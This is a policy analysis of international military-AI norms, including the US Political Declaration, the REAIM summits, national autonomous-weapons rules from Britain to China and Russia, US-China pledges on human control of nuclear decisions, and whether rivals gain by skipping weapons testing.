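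The United States does not appear to have withdrawn. The Congressional Research Service still listed the Declaration in March 2026 and mentioned no American withdrawal. The Trump administration has kept some of the Declaration's substance. In October 2025, the U.S. government's *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) told the United Nations that secure and robust AI would reduce unintentional harm in war. The June 2026 memorandum on military AI calls for reliable, tested systems.

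But the Trump administration has largely stopped promoting the Declaration. In *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards*, Stokes (2025) observed that Trump's AI Action Plan mostly avoided discussing military norms. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026), Horowitz and Kahn described the Declaration's work of helping other countries build expertise as "previously done".

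### The separate REAIM summits

The United States launched its Declaration in The Hague at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit has produced its own non-binding document. The American Declaration is separate from these documents, but reporters have often confused them.

| Document | Supporters | United States | China |
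|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by November 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | 57 at the summit | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at first, 40 by late February | No | No |

The confusion has mostly been about China. An article from the IET, a British engineering institution, described the American proposal for a declaration and then reported that the United States and China had "signed the declaration" with more than 60 other nations. China had backed the Call to Action, which required much less. It invited governments to develop national policies and to keep discussing responsible use. The organisers hadn't invited Russia, so it didn't endorse the Call. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa were also missing from the list of supporters.

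Nearly 100 countries took part in the Seoul summit of September 2024. This time China did not sign the resulting document, the Blueprint for Action (Fortune, 2024). The Blueprint was still non-binding, but it included the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that had been dropped from the American Declaration. That addition doesn't fully explain China's refusal, since two months later Xi accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

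The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed the Pathways to Action at the time. By 26 February, 40 had signed, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). An undated list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, so more governments seem to have joined later.

The Spanish list also happens to be as long as the State Department's November 2023 list of partners, and 34 governments are on both. The 11 governments only on the Spanish list include Norway, the Philippines, Pakistan and Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, are only on the State Department's.

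### Why the United States and China stayed out

American officials had explained their objections to this kind of agreement three months before A Coruña. On 6 November 2025, a United Nations committee approved a resolution on military AI by 163 votes to 5. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution the year before, voted against it. It argued that the text risked "creating a global governance regime" with central control over both the technology and American troops, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, sponsored the resolution, and one of its main practical steps was a three-day informal discussion in Geneva. The administration's refusal to sign in Spain isn't surprising if it saw this resolution as a threat.

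China's public position is harder to interpret. Its delegate in A Coruña, Li Chijiang, said that weapons should always remain under human control, that countries should stop pursuing absolute military advantage, and that the United Nations should have a larger role. The foreign ministry's account of his remarks, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, doesn't explain why China refused to sign.

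Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, gave several reasons. He wrote that China considered phrases such as "responsible use" too vague, feared that the rules would preserve Western dominance, and wanted freedom to develop its own military AI while it caught up. He thought the United States wanted to protect its lead, and he argued that both countries worried about rivals breaking rules that nobody could verify. These are a journalist's interpretations, not official Chinese explanations, but the last closely matches the race-to-the-bottom theory.

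Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans made a similar point in a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). He said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did. If they would be content with restrictions that everyone kept, their problem is closer to the Stag Hunt described earlier, and better reassurance could help.

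Many smaller countries had other reasons to hesitate. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe made some governments unwilling to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears that the United States might annex Greenland. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process, said some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

The text partly supports Afina's explanation. The 2026 REAIM document recommends audit trails, incident reports, a responsible official in each relevant department, visits to military facilities and ways to communicate in a crisis. A rival could learn more from these steps than from another statement of principles. But the document only "invites" states to take them, and it limits visits to what is feasible and consistent with national security. A government that disliked one of these steps could have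 signed and skipped it, so the content alone probably doesn't explain why fewer states signed than in Seoul.

### Did endorsement change what anyone did?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how endorsing armed forces tested or used AI before and after they signed. Without one, it is hard to credit the Declaration for safer conduct, even when an endorser is careful. Of the 45 partners on the State Department's list, 28 belonged to NATO, which had adopted principles close to the Pentagon's in 2021, so their signatures mostly repeated an earlier promise.

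The US record gives little reason to think that endorsement changes conduct. The United States wrote the first draft and had followed related principles since 2020, yet an October 2026 government audit found Pentagon AI projects inconsistent with those principles. Endorsement probably had a better chance of changing conduct in a country such as Malawi, which had less experience with military AI and could learn from other members. But Malawi's choices do little to reduce the pressure on the United States or China to cut back on testing.

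Kahn (2024), a researcher at Georgetown University, argues in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* that wide support matters even if no single signature changes much. AI spreads quickly because much of it comes from private companies, so many armed forces will use it. A shared list gives them a common idea of what responsible use involves. Kahn notes that the endorsers came from all five of the United Nations' regional groups. She expects the Declaration to work alongside other agreements, as several narrow measures did in the Cold War, including a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea.

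Kahn also criticises the United States for initially doing little to encourage other countries to adopt policies similar to Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012. She thinks it could have made more progress if it had done more early on.

Depp agrees that the Declaration is worthwhile but argues that talking only to governments that already agree "is simply writing down an existing norm". He wanted American diplomats to concentrate on undecided countries in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. Russia looked much harder to persuade. In May 2023, one of its diplomats told a United Nations debate that many delegations put human control first but Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

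Kahn's Cold War examples strengthen Depp's point, because the hotline and the agreement on incidents at sea included the Soviet Union. Neither would have been much use if the United States had signed only with Britain and Canada. Kahn has described the Declaration's contents as "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to". If so, signing is an easy promise to make, and a rival learns very little from it.

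But some endorsers were themselves a problem. Libya, the scene of the disputed Kargu-2 attack, and Türkiye, where the drone's maker is based, both signed in 2023. The statement on exports that was dropped from the February text would have committed endorsers to discuss sales of such drones.

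## Have other states adopted similar limits?

A signature on a joint document is weaker evidence of reciprocity than a limit a state puts on its own forces. To count as matching another state's standard, such a limit should meet four conditions:

- it comes after the other state's standard;
- it resembles that standard in content;
- a rival adopts it, and not only an ally;
- it changes what the state builds or how its forces use it.

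The condition about rivals matters because the United States was never racing Britain or Japan, so their limits do little to ease the pressure on it. The condition about conduct is the hardest to check. Even a limit that meets all four conditions may not be a response to the earlier one, since two armies that want reliable weapons can adopt similar rules independently.

### Britain

Britain's policy looks stricter than the American one. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) states that the country "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" for any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. US Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass senior review.

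Much of the difference comes from definitions. The ministry accepts that human involvement can mean setting a weapon's operating limits in advance, without anyone supervising it in real time. Its example is a warship that may have to fire on hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. The US Army's imaginary tank-hunting drone, which a soldier confines to an area on a map, might also count as having human involvement. Britain could therefore own a weapon that the Pentagon would call autonomous and still say, by its own definition, that it has no fully autonomous weapons.

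Britain probably didn't copy its central limit from the United States. In 2011, a year before the first Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, Britain's Ministry of Defence said it did not intend to develop systems that operated without human intervention in the weapons chain of command.

American influence on Britain's ethical principles for military AI is more plausible. The ministry consulted more than 100 experts from around the world over more than 18 months. Its advisory panel included a researcher then on exchange at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, who took part in a personal capacity. But the panel had no role in the policy on autonomous weapons.

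British officials also hoped to influence other countries. They wrote that a safe approach to AI would let Britain "set a positive example", and that ignoring the risks could worsen other countries' irresponsible behaviour. Yet they didn't want to rule out weapons at the design stage, because "early self-imposed limitations" might be arbitrary and soon out of date.

The ministry turned its principles into instructions in a 2024 directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The directive's approval system is the closest British equivalent to the Pentagon's senior review, but it is based on a project's risk rather than the type of weapon, and it covers software for personnel departments as well as drones.

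| Ethical risk rating | Who must approve the project |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as its investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the armed forces or ministry that runs the project |

The rating measures the risk that remains after safeguards, assuming they work as intended. A team that is very confident in its safeguards could therefore keep a dangerous project away from the most senior officials. The ministry does give special attention to AI that helps apply physical force.

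Some of the requirements resemble the Pentagon's quite closely. Teams must limit a system's behaviour, which can include limits on time and area. They must also safely stop development or use if severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present. Staff must withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

However, the ministry allows projects to "tailor" requirements they can't meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. The directive's cover note calls it in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", because the tools needed to carry it out were still in development. The ministry also declines to list acceptable systems because it says acceptability depends on how a system works rather than what it does.

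There is some evidence that Britain has implemented the directive. Each major organisation in the Ministry of Defence has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. This is an administrative change, but there doesn't seem to be any public record of the directive stopping or altering a British weapon.

### France, NATO, Japan and Australia

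France publicly rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons in April 2019, when its defence minister, Florence Parly, said the country would not entrust decisions of life and death to a machine acting beyond human control. Two years later, the ministry's ethics committee explained that this excluded weapons that could change their own rules of operation and attack without any assessment by commanders, but it accepted partly autonomous lethal weapons under certain conditions. As in Britain, the refusal is narrower than it first appears. A drone that chooses which tanks to attack, within fixed limits it cannot rewrite, might be permitted.

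The clearest case of copying is probably NATO. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for AI, which had to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In October 2021 NATO adopted six:

| Pentagon principle, 2020 | Closest NATO principle, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Responsibility and accountability |
| Equitable | Bias mitigation |
| Traceable | Explainability and traceability |
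| Reliable | Reliability |
| Governable | Governability |
| No separate principle | Lawfulness |

The American and NATO lists both use "governable", an unusual word for a machine that people can switch off or disengage, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The United States is also NATO's most powerful member and helped write the alliance's list. The American example clearly spread here, but among countries that plan to fight together. One reason the British ministry gives for its own directive is that allies with similar safeguards can more easily trust and use each other's systems.

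Japan's Ministry of Defense followed in June 2025 with guidelines for research and development on military equipment that uses AI. Officials sort projects into high and low risk, and high-risk projects must pass legal, policy and technical reviews. The ministry will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons with no human involvement. The Pentagon also reviews weapons before development, and Japan is a close American ally, so Japan seems likely to have borrowed something from the Pentagon. But Japan had already said at UN weapons talks in 2019 that it had no plans for fully autonomous lethal weapons.

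Australia reached a similar position by describing its existing practices. In a 2019 paper for the same talks, it set out nine stages at which people control a weapon, from legal and policy design to evaluation after use. Many of these controls existed long before diplomats began discussing military AI.

International law also explains part of the resemblance between these policies. Britain, France, Japan and Australia have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires each member to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. A state that already reviews weapons under this rule can add questions about software with only a small change.

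The allies' policies are therefore partly copied, but much of the agreement arose independently. These policies make it easier for friendly armies to work together, but an American planner who is open to reassurance would barely change their estimate of the chance that Russia or China is being careful, which is the worrying one.

### China's proposal at the UN weapons talks

China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons, something the United States has never done. On 13 April 2018, its delegation told the UN talks in Geneva that it wanted to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban would cover only their use, so states could still develop and build them.

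*China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) points out that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day as the proposal. The contest didn't contradict the proposal, which would ban using such swarms but not developing them. That gives a rival a reason not to be reassured, because an army could stockpile the swarms and then need only an order to use them.

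China's definition of the weapons also made the proposal narrow. China's 2018 position paper listed five characteristics, and its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeated them as the basic features of an "unacceptable" weapon. The 2022 paper suggests a legal ban on weapons with all five. Such a ban would prohibit little, as the American tank-hunting drone shows.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Does the drone have it? |
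|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No person intervenes or has control during the entire task | Arguably, since the soldier does nothing after launch |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it starts | No, if the operator can call it back |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills whatever the conditions or targets | No, because it looks for one model of tank |
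| Evolution | It learns by itself and exceeds human expectations | No, if its software stays fixed during the mission |

A weapon with all five would be of little use to any commander, because it would attack friends and enemies alike and nobody could call it off. A state gives up almost nothing by renouncing such a weapon, so China's offer to do so gives a rival very little evidence of its intentions. The French definition has a similar weakness, though it depends on fewer conditions.

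The Chinese military used a broader definition for its own purposes. Its 2011 dictionary of military terms, which Kania quotes, described an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets, a description the American drone easily fits.

To explain the gap, Kania suggested that Beijing might have backed a ban to put pressure on democracies, whose voters care more about killer robots, while keeping its own options open. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), treats international law partly as a means of struggle and tries to restrict opponents with it. If Kania is right, China was trying to exploit American restraint. But the proposal's history is also consistent with indecision. In December 2016 China supported a binding protocol like the one that bans blinding lasers, and its April 2018 paper dropped that support only days before its delegation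 called for a ban.

### China's rules for its own forces

In December 2021 China submitted a broader paper to a UN conference. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called it the country's first proposal to regulate military uses of AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2021). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) calls on states to keep weapons under human control, train operators, make people accountable and avoid using immature technology where the consequences could be serious.

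Much of this resembles the Pentagon's rules and principles, which came earlier. The Chinese text goes further in one respect by asking states to try to ensure that people can suspend a weapon at any time. If enemy jamming cut the American drone's radio link in flight, Directive 3000.09 would let it continue within its time and area limits, provided officials had approved it to work that way. Read strictly, the Chinese principle means an army should avoid fielding a drone that nobody could stop once the link failed.

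But the paper addresses "countries", not the PLA, and it neither requires approval from any Chinese general nor names a test that a weapon must pass. The 2022 working paper distinguishes weapons that states should prohibit from "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous if people can suspend them, and lets each state choose its own measures for the latter. By November 2025, China's *Working paper* (2025) for the members of the UN weapons convention offered only general principles, such as "AI for good" and a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns.

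China does not appear to have published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot tell what its engineers must prove before the PLA accepts an autonomous weapon. Information about which autonomous weapons the PLA has fielded is also poor. In 2019, US Secretary of Defense Mark Esper said Chinese companies were selling drones they advertised as fully autonomous, including in lethal strikes. His account of sales material doesn't establish what the drones could do or whether the PLA used them that way.

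China has reasons to take some care with autonomous weapons even without a published rule. Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, partly because the technology was unreliable and partly because Chinese commanders like centralised control. The PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party and is reluctant to trust its own junior officers, so it has little reason to trust a machine. If Kania is right, China may keep people in charge of important decisions whatever the Pentagon publishes. The two countries' practice would then be similar without either influencing the other.

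China therefore meets the timing condition and part of the content condition. Nobody outside the Chinese government can show that the Pentagon's example led China to change any of its weapons.

### Russia

Russia has been more openly opposed to new limits. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the UN talks take place, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

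Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, supporters of a treaty had dropped that demand and offered to negotiate an "instrument" whose legal force states would settle later. Russia still reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. An hour and a half later, both terms had been removed, and states agreed instead to spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" a text.

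JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russian diplomats argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier Russian paper on the need to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States also opposed a treaty mandate because it preferred voluntary norms. The two rivals seem to have taken similar positions on binding law, though Russia fought harder over the wording. Russia's objections therefore don't show that it rejected an American example of restraint.

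The United States has a published national rule, but Russia does not appear to have one with comparable tests and approvals.

Russia's best-known recent weapon of this kind is the V2U, a loitering munition it deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and Just Security cites reports that it can find, choose and attack targets by itself where jamming blocks radio control. Ukraine has wreckage to examine, but as Russia's enemy it also has a reason to emphasise the danger.

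Even if the description is accurate, the V2U may still meet the American standard, because the Pentagon could approve a similar weapon. That depends largely on how Russia tested it, how well it distinguishes soldiers from civilians, and whether commanders limit where and how long it searches for targets, none of which is public. Foreign planners can therefore see that Russia was willing to field an autonomous weapon quickly, but not how much safety it gave up to do so.

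### Ukraine

Ukraine had its own limit early in the war. In January 2023 Yaroslav Honchar, who helped found the Ukrainian drone organisation Aerorozvidka, told the Associated Press that military leaders prohibited fully independent lethal weapons. He added that Ukraine had not crossed that line "yet". In the same report Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation, called such drones a logical and inevitable next step.

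The prohibition may have lasted less than a year. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had attacked Russian forces without human oversight, though only on a small scale. This is a manufacturer's claim, not proof. It also isn't clear whether commanders had lifted the prohibition, made an exception or not enforced it.

Jamming is the most obvious explanation for the change. A drone that needs an operator's approval becomes useless when it loses its radio link, while one that can finish the attack alone still works. Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 raid, was a compromise in which onboard software could identify and rank targets but operators made the final choice.

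Ukraine may have loosened its limit before any Russian breach, since the reported attacks by Saker's drones came more than a year before Russia's V2U. This doesn't fit a simple account in which a careful state keeps its limit until its rival cheats. A state fighting for survival may drop a limit out of battlefield need, whatever the other side has promised.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

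The limit that a rival has come closest to matching is human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it used in the systems around them. In July 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep people in control of and involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon repeated the American promise in its review of nuclear policy that October.

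The three allies made their pledge without waiting for China or Russia, so it tested whether rivals would follow. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said publicly that the United States would welcome a similar statement from both countries. Osgood's rules advise inviting a response in much this way.

China was slow to affirm a similar limit. Biden and Xi reached no agreement on the subject when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and in September 2024 China declined to sign the Seoul summit document, which contained a nuclear pledge. The two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'*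 (2024), a Reuters report, states that the official Chinese summary made the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters it was the first time the two countries had made this statement.

The Lima sentence is narrower than the three allies' pledge of July 2022, which also covers actions that inform a decision, such as judging whether a radar signal comes from a real missile. Under the Lima wording, a president could make the final choice based on a warning that no person had checked. If the software were wrong, he would have very little chance of making a good decision.

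Trump and Xi returned to the subject in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a television interview the next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what he considered a major achievement of the trip.

Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent giving two versions of the agreement. In one, people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first is much broader and might cover a drone's choice of which tank to attack. The second might be satisfied if a general ordered an offensive and let machines choose every target.

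Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. China's own account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) said that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

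| Date | Governments | Where they stated it | What people would control |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Joint paper | All actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States and China | Each government's summary of the Lima meeting | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2026 | United States and China | Bessent's interview and China's own account | "Any military decisions" or "major" operations, in Bessent's versions; AI in general, in China's |

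The Shenzhen promise is therefore broader than the Lima one, but the evidence for it is weaker. A foreign government can quote the Lima sentence back at either side, but it would have trouble showing that anyone had broken the Shenzhen agreement, because the two sides have not published a common version of it.

### Did the early pledges cause the later agreement?

The order of events somewhat supports the idea that other states adopted similar limits. The three allies made a clear promise, the United States asked China to match it, and China did so within about two years. The promise was also the kind of simple limit that Schelling expected rivals to copy.

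Sullivan would not say what had changed China's mind. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," he told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He also said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. If neither side was planning to do this, neither had to cancel a programme or change a procedure to comply.

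China also had its own reasons to support the rule. Its 2021 paper called for human control over weapons before the allies made their joint nuclear pledge, and a leadership that insists on central control would be unlikely to want software making its most important military decision. Bessent said the Shenzhen agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That is a good reason to expect both sides to keep the agreement, but it also makes the agreement weak evidence that they would accept a limit on something they were competing over.

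The promise was easy to make, but that doesn't fully explain China's decision, because China could have made it in 2023. It may have held back to get something in return, or because it disliked appearing to follow an American lead. The promise also isn't easy for every nuclear state. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might want a machine that could retaliate after their deaths. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter for this purpose, although, according to published accounts, officers in a protected bunker kept the final decision.

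Russia heard the same pledges and received the same request in May 2024, but it does not appear to have made a similar promise. The allies' example therefore wasn't enough by itself. It probably gave China and the United States convenient wording for a limit they both already wanted, and regular meetings between their presidents gave them an occasion to announce it.

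## Can a rival gain by ignoring the standard?

A promise to keep AI away from the decision to use nuclear weapons is fairly easy to match, since few governments want software making that choice. Rivals have more reason to ignore rules on testing and approving ordinary autonomous weapons, because that might give them a military advantage. For a rival to exploit Directive 3000.09 in this way, four things have to be true:

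1. The directive slows American weapons down or narrows what American forces field.
2. The rival bears no similar burden.
3. The resulting gap matters in war.
4. The United States can't close the gap in time once it notices.

If any of these is false, the rival may still win, but not because of the directive. For example, a country that pulls ahead by building more drone factories hasn't exploited another country's restraint.

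### The case for exploitation

NSPM-11, the June 2026 order to update the directive, asserts the first two claims, that bureaucracy slowed American adoption and that competitors used AI with little regard for human oversight. The best argument for the other two is that a rival learns by using its weapons. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that Russia keeps improving its V2U attack drone "unburdened by the ethical or regulatory limits the West has". Russian engineers learn from each mission how jamming, weather and camouflage affect their software. Bondar and Mande argue that the United States "cannot match that learning rate by deliberating".

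By one estimate, drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Jamming can disable most of those drones, so an army whose drones kept working would have a large advantage. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy rests on the same idea. "We must weaponise learning speed," he wrote, as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*.

People are also too slow to make some decisions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Pirate Wires that space-based interceptors in Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, would have about 90 seconds to see, target and shoot down a missile. According to SecurityWeek, the military wants to give swarms of armed drones more autonomy to compete with rivals such as China that could do the same. A side whose drones wait for an operator may lose them before they fire if its rival's drones don't wait.

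Michael, however, was complaining about Anthropic's restrictions on Claude, which were stricter than the directive. The directive bans neither kind of weapon. As under secretary for research and engineering, Michael is also one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

### Has the directive slowed American weapons?

There is no publicly documented case of the Pentagon delaying, changing or cancelling a weapon because of the directive. NSPM-11 criticizes "undue bureaucracy", and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) states that the rule on human judgment has long caused friction between fast purchasing and legal or ethical review, but neither names a weapon.

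The best evidence that the directive has a downside comes from officers who thought it was stricter than it is. In a 2022 CSIS commentary, Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, gave two examples from 2021. Colonel Marc Pelini, who oversaw requirements at the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human in the decision to fire. General Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, said much the same about lethal force against people. The policy required neither, and Allen noted that the counter-drone uses Pelini thought forbidden were exempt even from senior review.

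If Pelini's office left automatic modes out of its plans for that reason, American troops may have had weaker protection against drones than the rules allowed. Allen didn't identify any design that changed as a result. But the misunderstanding went beyond two officers. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recalls that many people inside the Pentagon believed the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. He warns that these myths create "imaginary — and then real — barriers" to developing such weapons.

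The Pentagon tried to correct this misunderstanding in 2023. Horowitz told Defense One (2023) that officials wanted the exemptions to read as exemptions from senior review, rather than as "a list of what you can or can't do". It didn't entirely work, since a defence official was still telling reporters in June 2026 that the directive kept a human in the loop. A rival benefits as much if Americans wrongly believe a rule restricts them as if it really did, but the Pentagon could fix the misunderstanding by explaining the directive better, without weakening it.

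The review itself might also put people off. Allen called it "incredibly rigorous" and thought the best proof was that no Pentagon organisation had tried to pass it. He worried that it could become insurmountable if engineers had to repeat it each time they retrained a weapon's software, which might be whenever an enemy changed its camouflage. Horowitz describes the review as a simple checklist based on existing rules. They may disagree partly because Allen was writing about the 2012 version, before the Pentagon created a working group to help programmes through the process and limited repeat reviews to substantial changes. Horowitz also ran the office that rewrote the directive, so he has a stake in its reputation.

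He argues that the directive places no "undue burden" on the armed services, because it mostly collects requirements that every weapon must meet anyway. If he is right, the testing would take place without the directive, and the only added delay comes from the two extra rounds of approval. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published how long those take.

Some signs suggest that American forces use less autonomy than their equipment allows. Operators reportedly make the final decision for Anduril's Altius drones. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, another American attack drone, could pursue a chosen target after losing their data link, but operators still flew them for most of the mission. Just Security notes that such restraint often reflects technical weaknesses, including vulnerability to hacking and unexpected reactions to the surroundings. These examples therefore don't show that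 the directive limited what American forces used.

Other causes of American slowness are better documented. CSIS provides the best argument for exploitation, but it blames the American lag on how the Pentagon organises its work. Each armed service builds its own command software, and much of the effort goes into connecting old equipment. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) likewise describes the Autonomous Warfare Command, announced in September, as a response to a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology. Allen told the Associated Press in 2023 that the Pentagon was still struggling to adopt the results of the last breakthrough in machine learning (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*).

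The Pentagon has also expanded its plans for autonomous weapons with the directive in force. It set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, then requested roughly $54 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027. The larger sum is only a request, and money doesn't guarantee working weapons, but a request that size suggests the directive doesn't seriously restrain the department.

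### Are rivals free of similar burdens?

Neither Russia nor China appears to have published an equivalent of the directive, but other things can slow a military down. China's commanders prefer central control, as described earlier, and Russia has had trouble with purchasing. The Russian army effectively shelved a twenty-year-old project to link all its forces and is now hurrying to build Svod, a counterpart to Delta, the Ukrainian software that combines information from drones and other sensors.

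Russian military theorists regard Delta as a clear Ukrainian advantage. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas, and it grew as front-line units asked for more. Russia had no published standard, but it still fell behind in software that both armies badly needed.

Russia's V2U drone comes closest to showing a rival gaining from fewer rules, but the evidence is uncertain. *Defining Autonomy* states that nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, though Russia has come closest, but later states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". If the first statement is right, Russia has an advanced experiment that it is testing in combat.

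Russia is using the V2U against Ukraine, whose forces don't follow the Pentagon's directive, so even great success with it wouldn't show that Russia had exploited American restraint. The danger to the United States is that Russia could apply what it has learned to a later war, or share it with China.

### Would a head start help?

Suppose the United States and a rival are at war, and each can launch 100 drones a month. The rival skips eight months of tests, and 50 of every 100 drones it launches hit the right target. The United States completes the tests and starts launching eight months after the rival, and 80 of every 100 of its drones hit the right target.

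After t months, the rival has made 50t correct hits and the United States 80(t − 8). The American total overtakes the rival's just after month 21, so in a shorter war the rival hits more targets. Each month, 50 of the rival's drones hit either nothing or something they shouldn't, possibly its own troops.

Learning can make the rival's lead permanent. If its engineers learn enough from eight months of combat to also reach 80 hits a month, the United States stays 400 hits behind. People who worry about Russia's learning rate have this situation in mind.

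The example makes two assumptions that favour the rival. The first is that the directive causes the whole eight-month delay. If the US Army would have spent six of those months testing anyway, the directive accounts for only two, or 160 hits. The second is that the war starts on the day the rival's drones are ready. If it starts eight months later, both armies have drones and the American ones work better, unless the rival has been learning in some other war.

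Whether a rival gains by skipping tests also depends on where it fights. Horowitz says that, as a rule of thumb, autonomous weapons are easier to use well on a "cleaner" battlefield. He thinks software that recognises enemy ships or aircraft is much easier to prove effective than software that attacks individual people, and that an autonomous tank would be among the hardest systems to build and test. A rival that skipped tests would therefore probably lose less when fighting over open ocean than in a city. This makes exploitation more plausible in a naval war with China, where Horowitz expects American forces to need autonomous weapons because their communications may be unreliable.

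### Safety as a military advantage

The main reply to the exploitation argument is that unreliable weapons hurt the side that uses them. A drone that attacks decoys wastes ammunition, and one that attacks friendly vehicles can inflict losses on its own side.

Soldiers may also refuse to rely on a weapon they don't trust. Horowitz argues that senior review can increase their confidence in unfamiliar systems and so make those systems more useful in war. He gives the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, as an example of an autonomous weapon that crews have used safely for decades. Crews normally control it directly but can switch it to automatic when too many threats arrive at once. The Navy has recently used it against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Its record shows that crews will let a machine choose targets once it has proved reliable, but the Phalanx is exempt from senior review,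 so their trust in it can't have come from that review.

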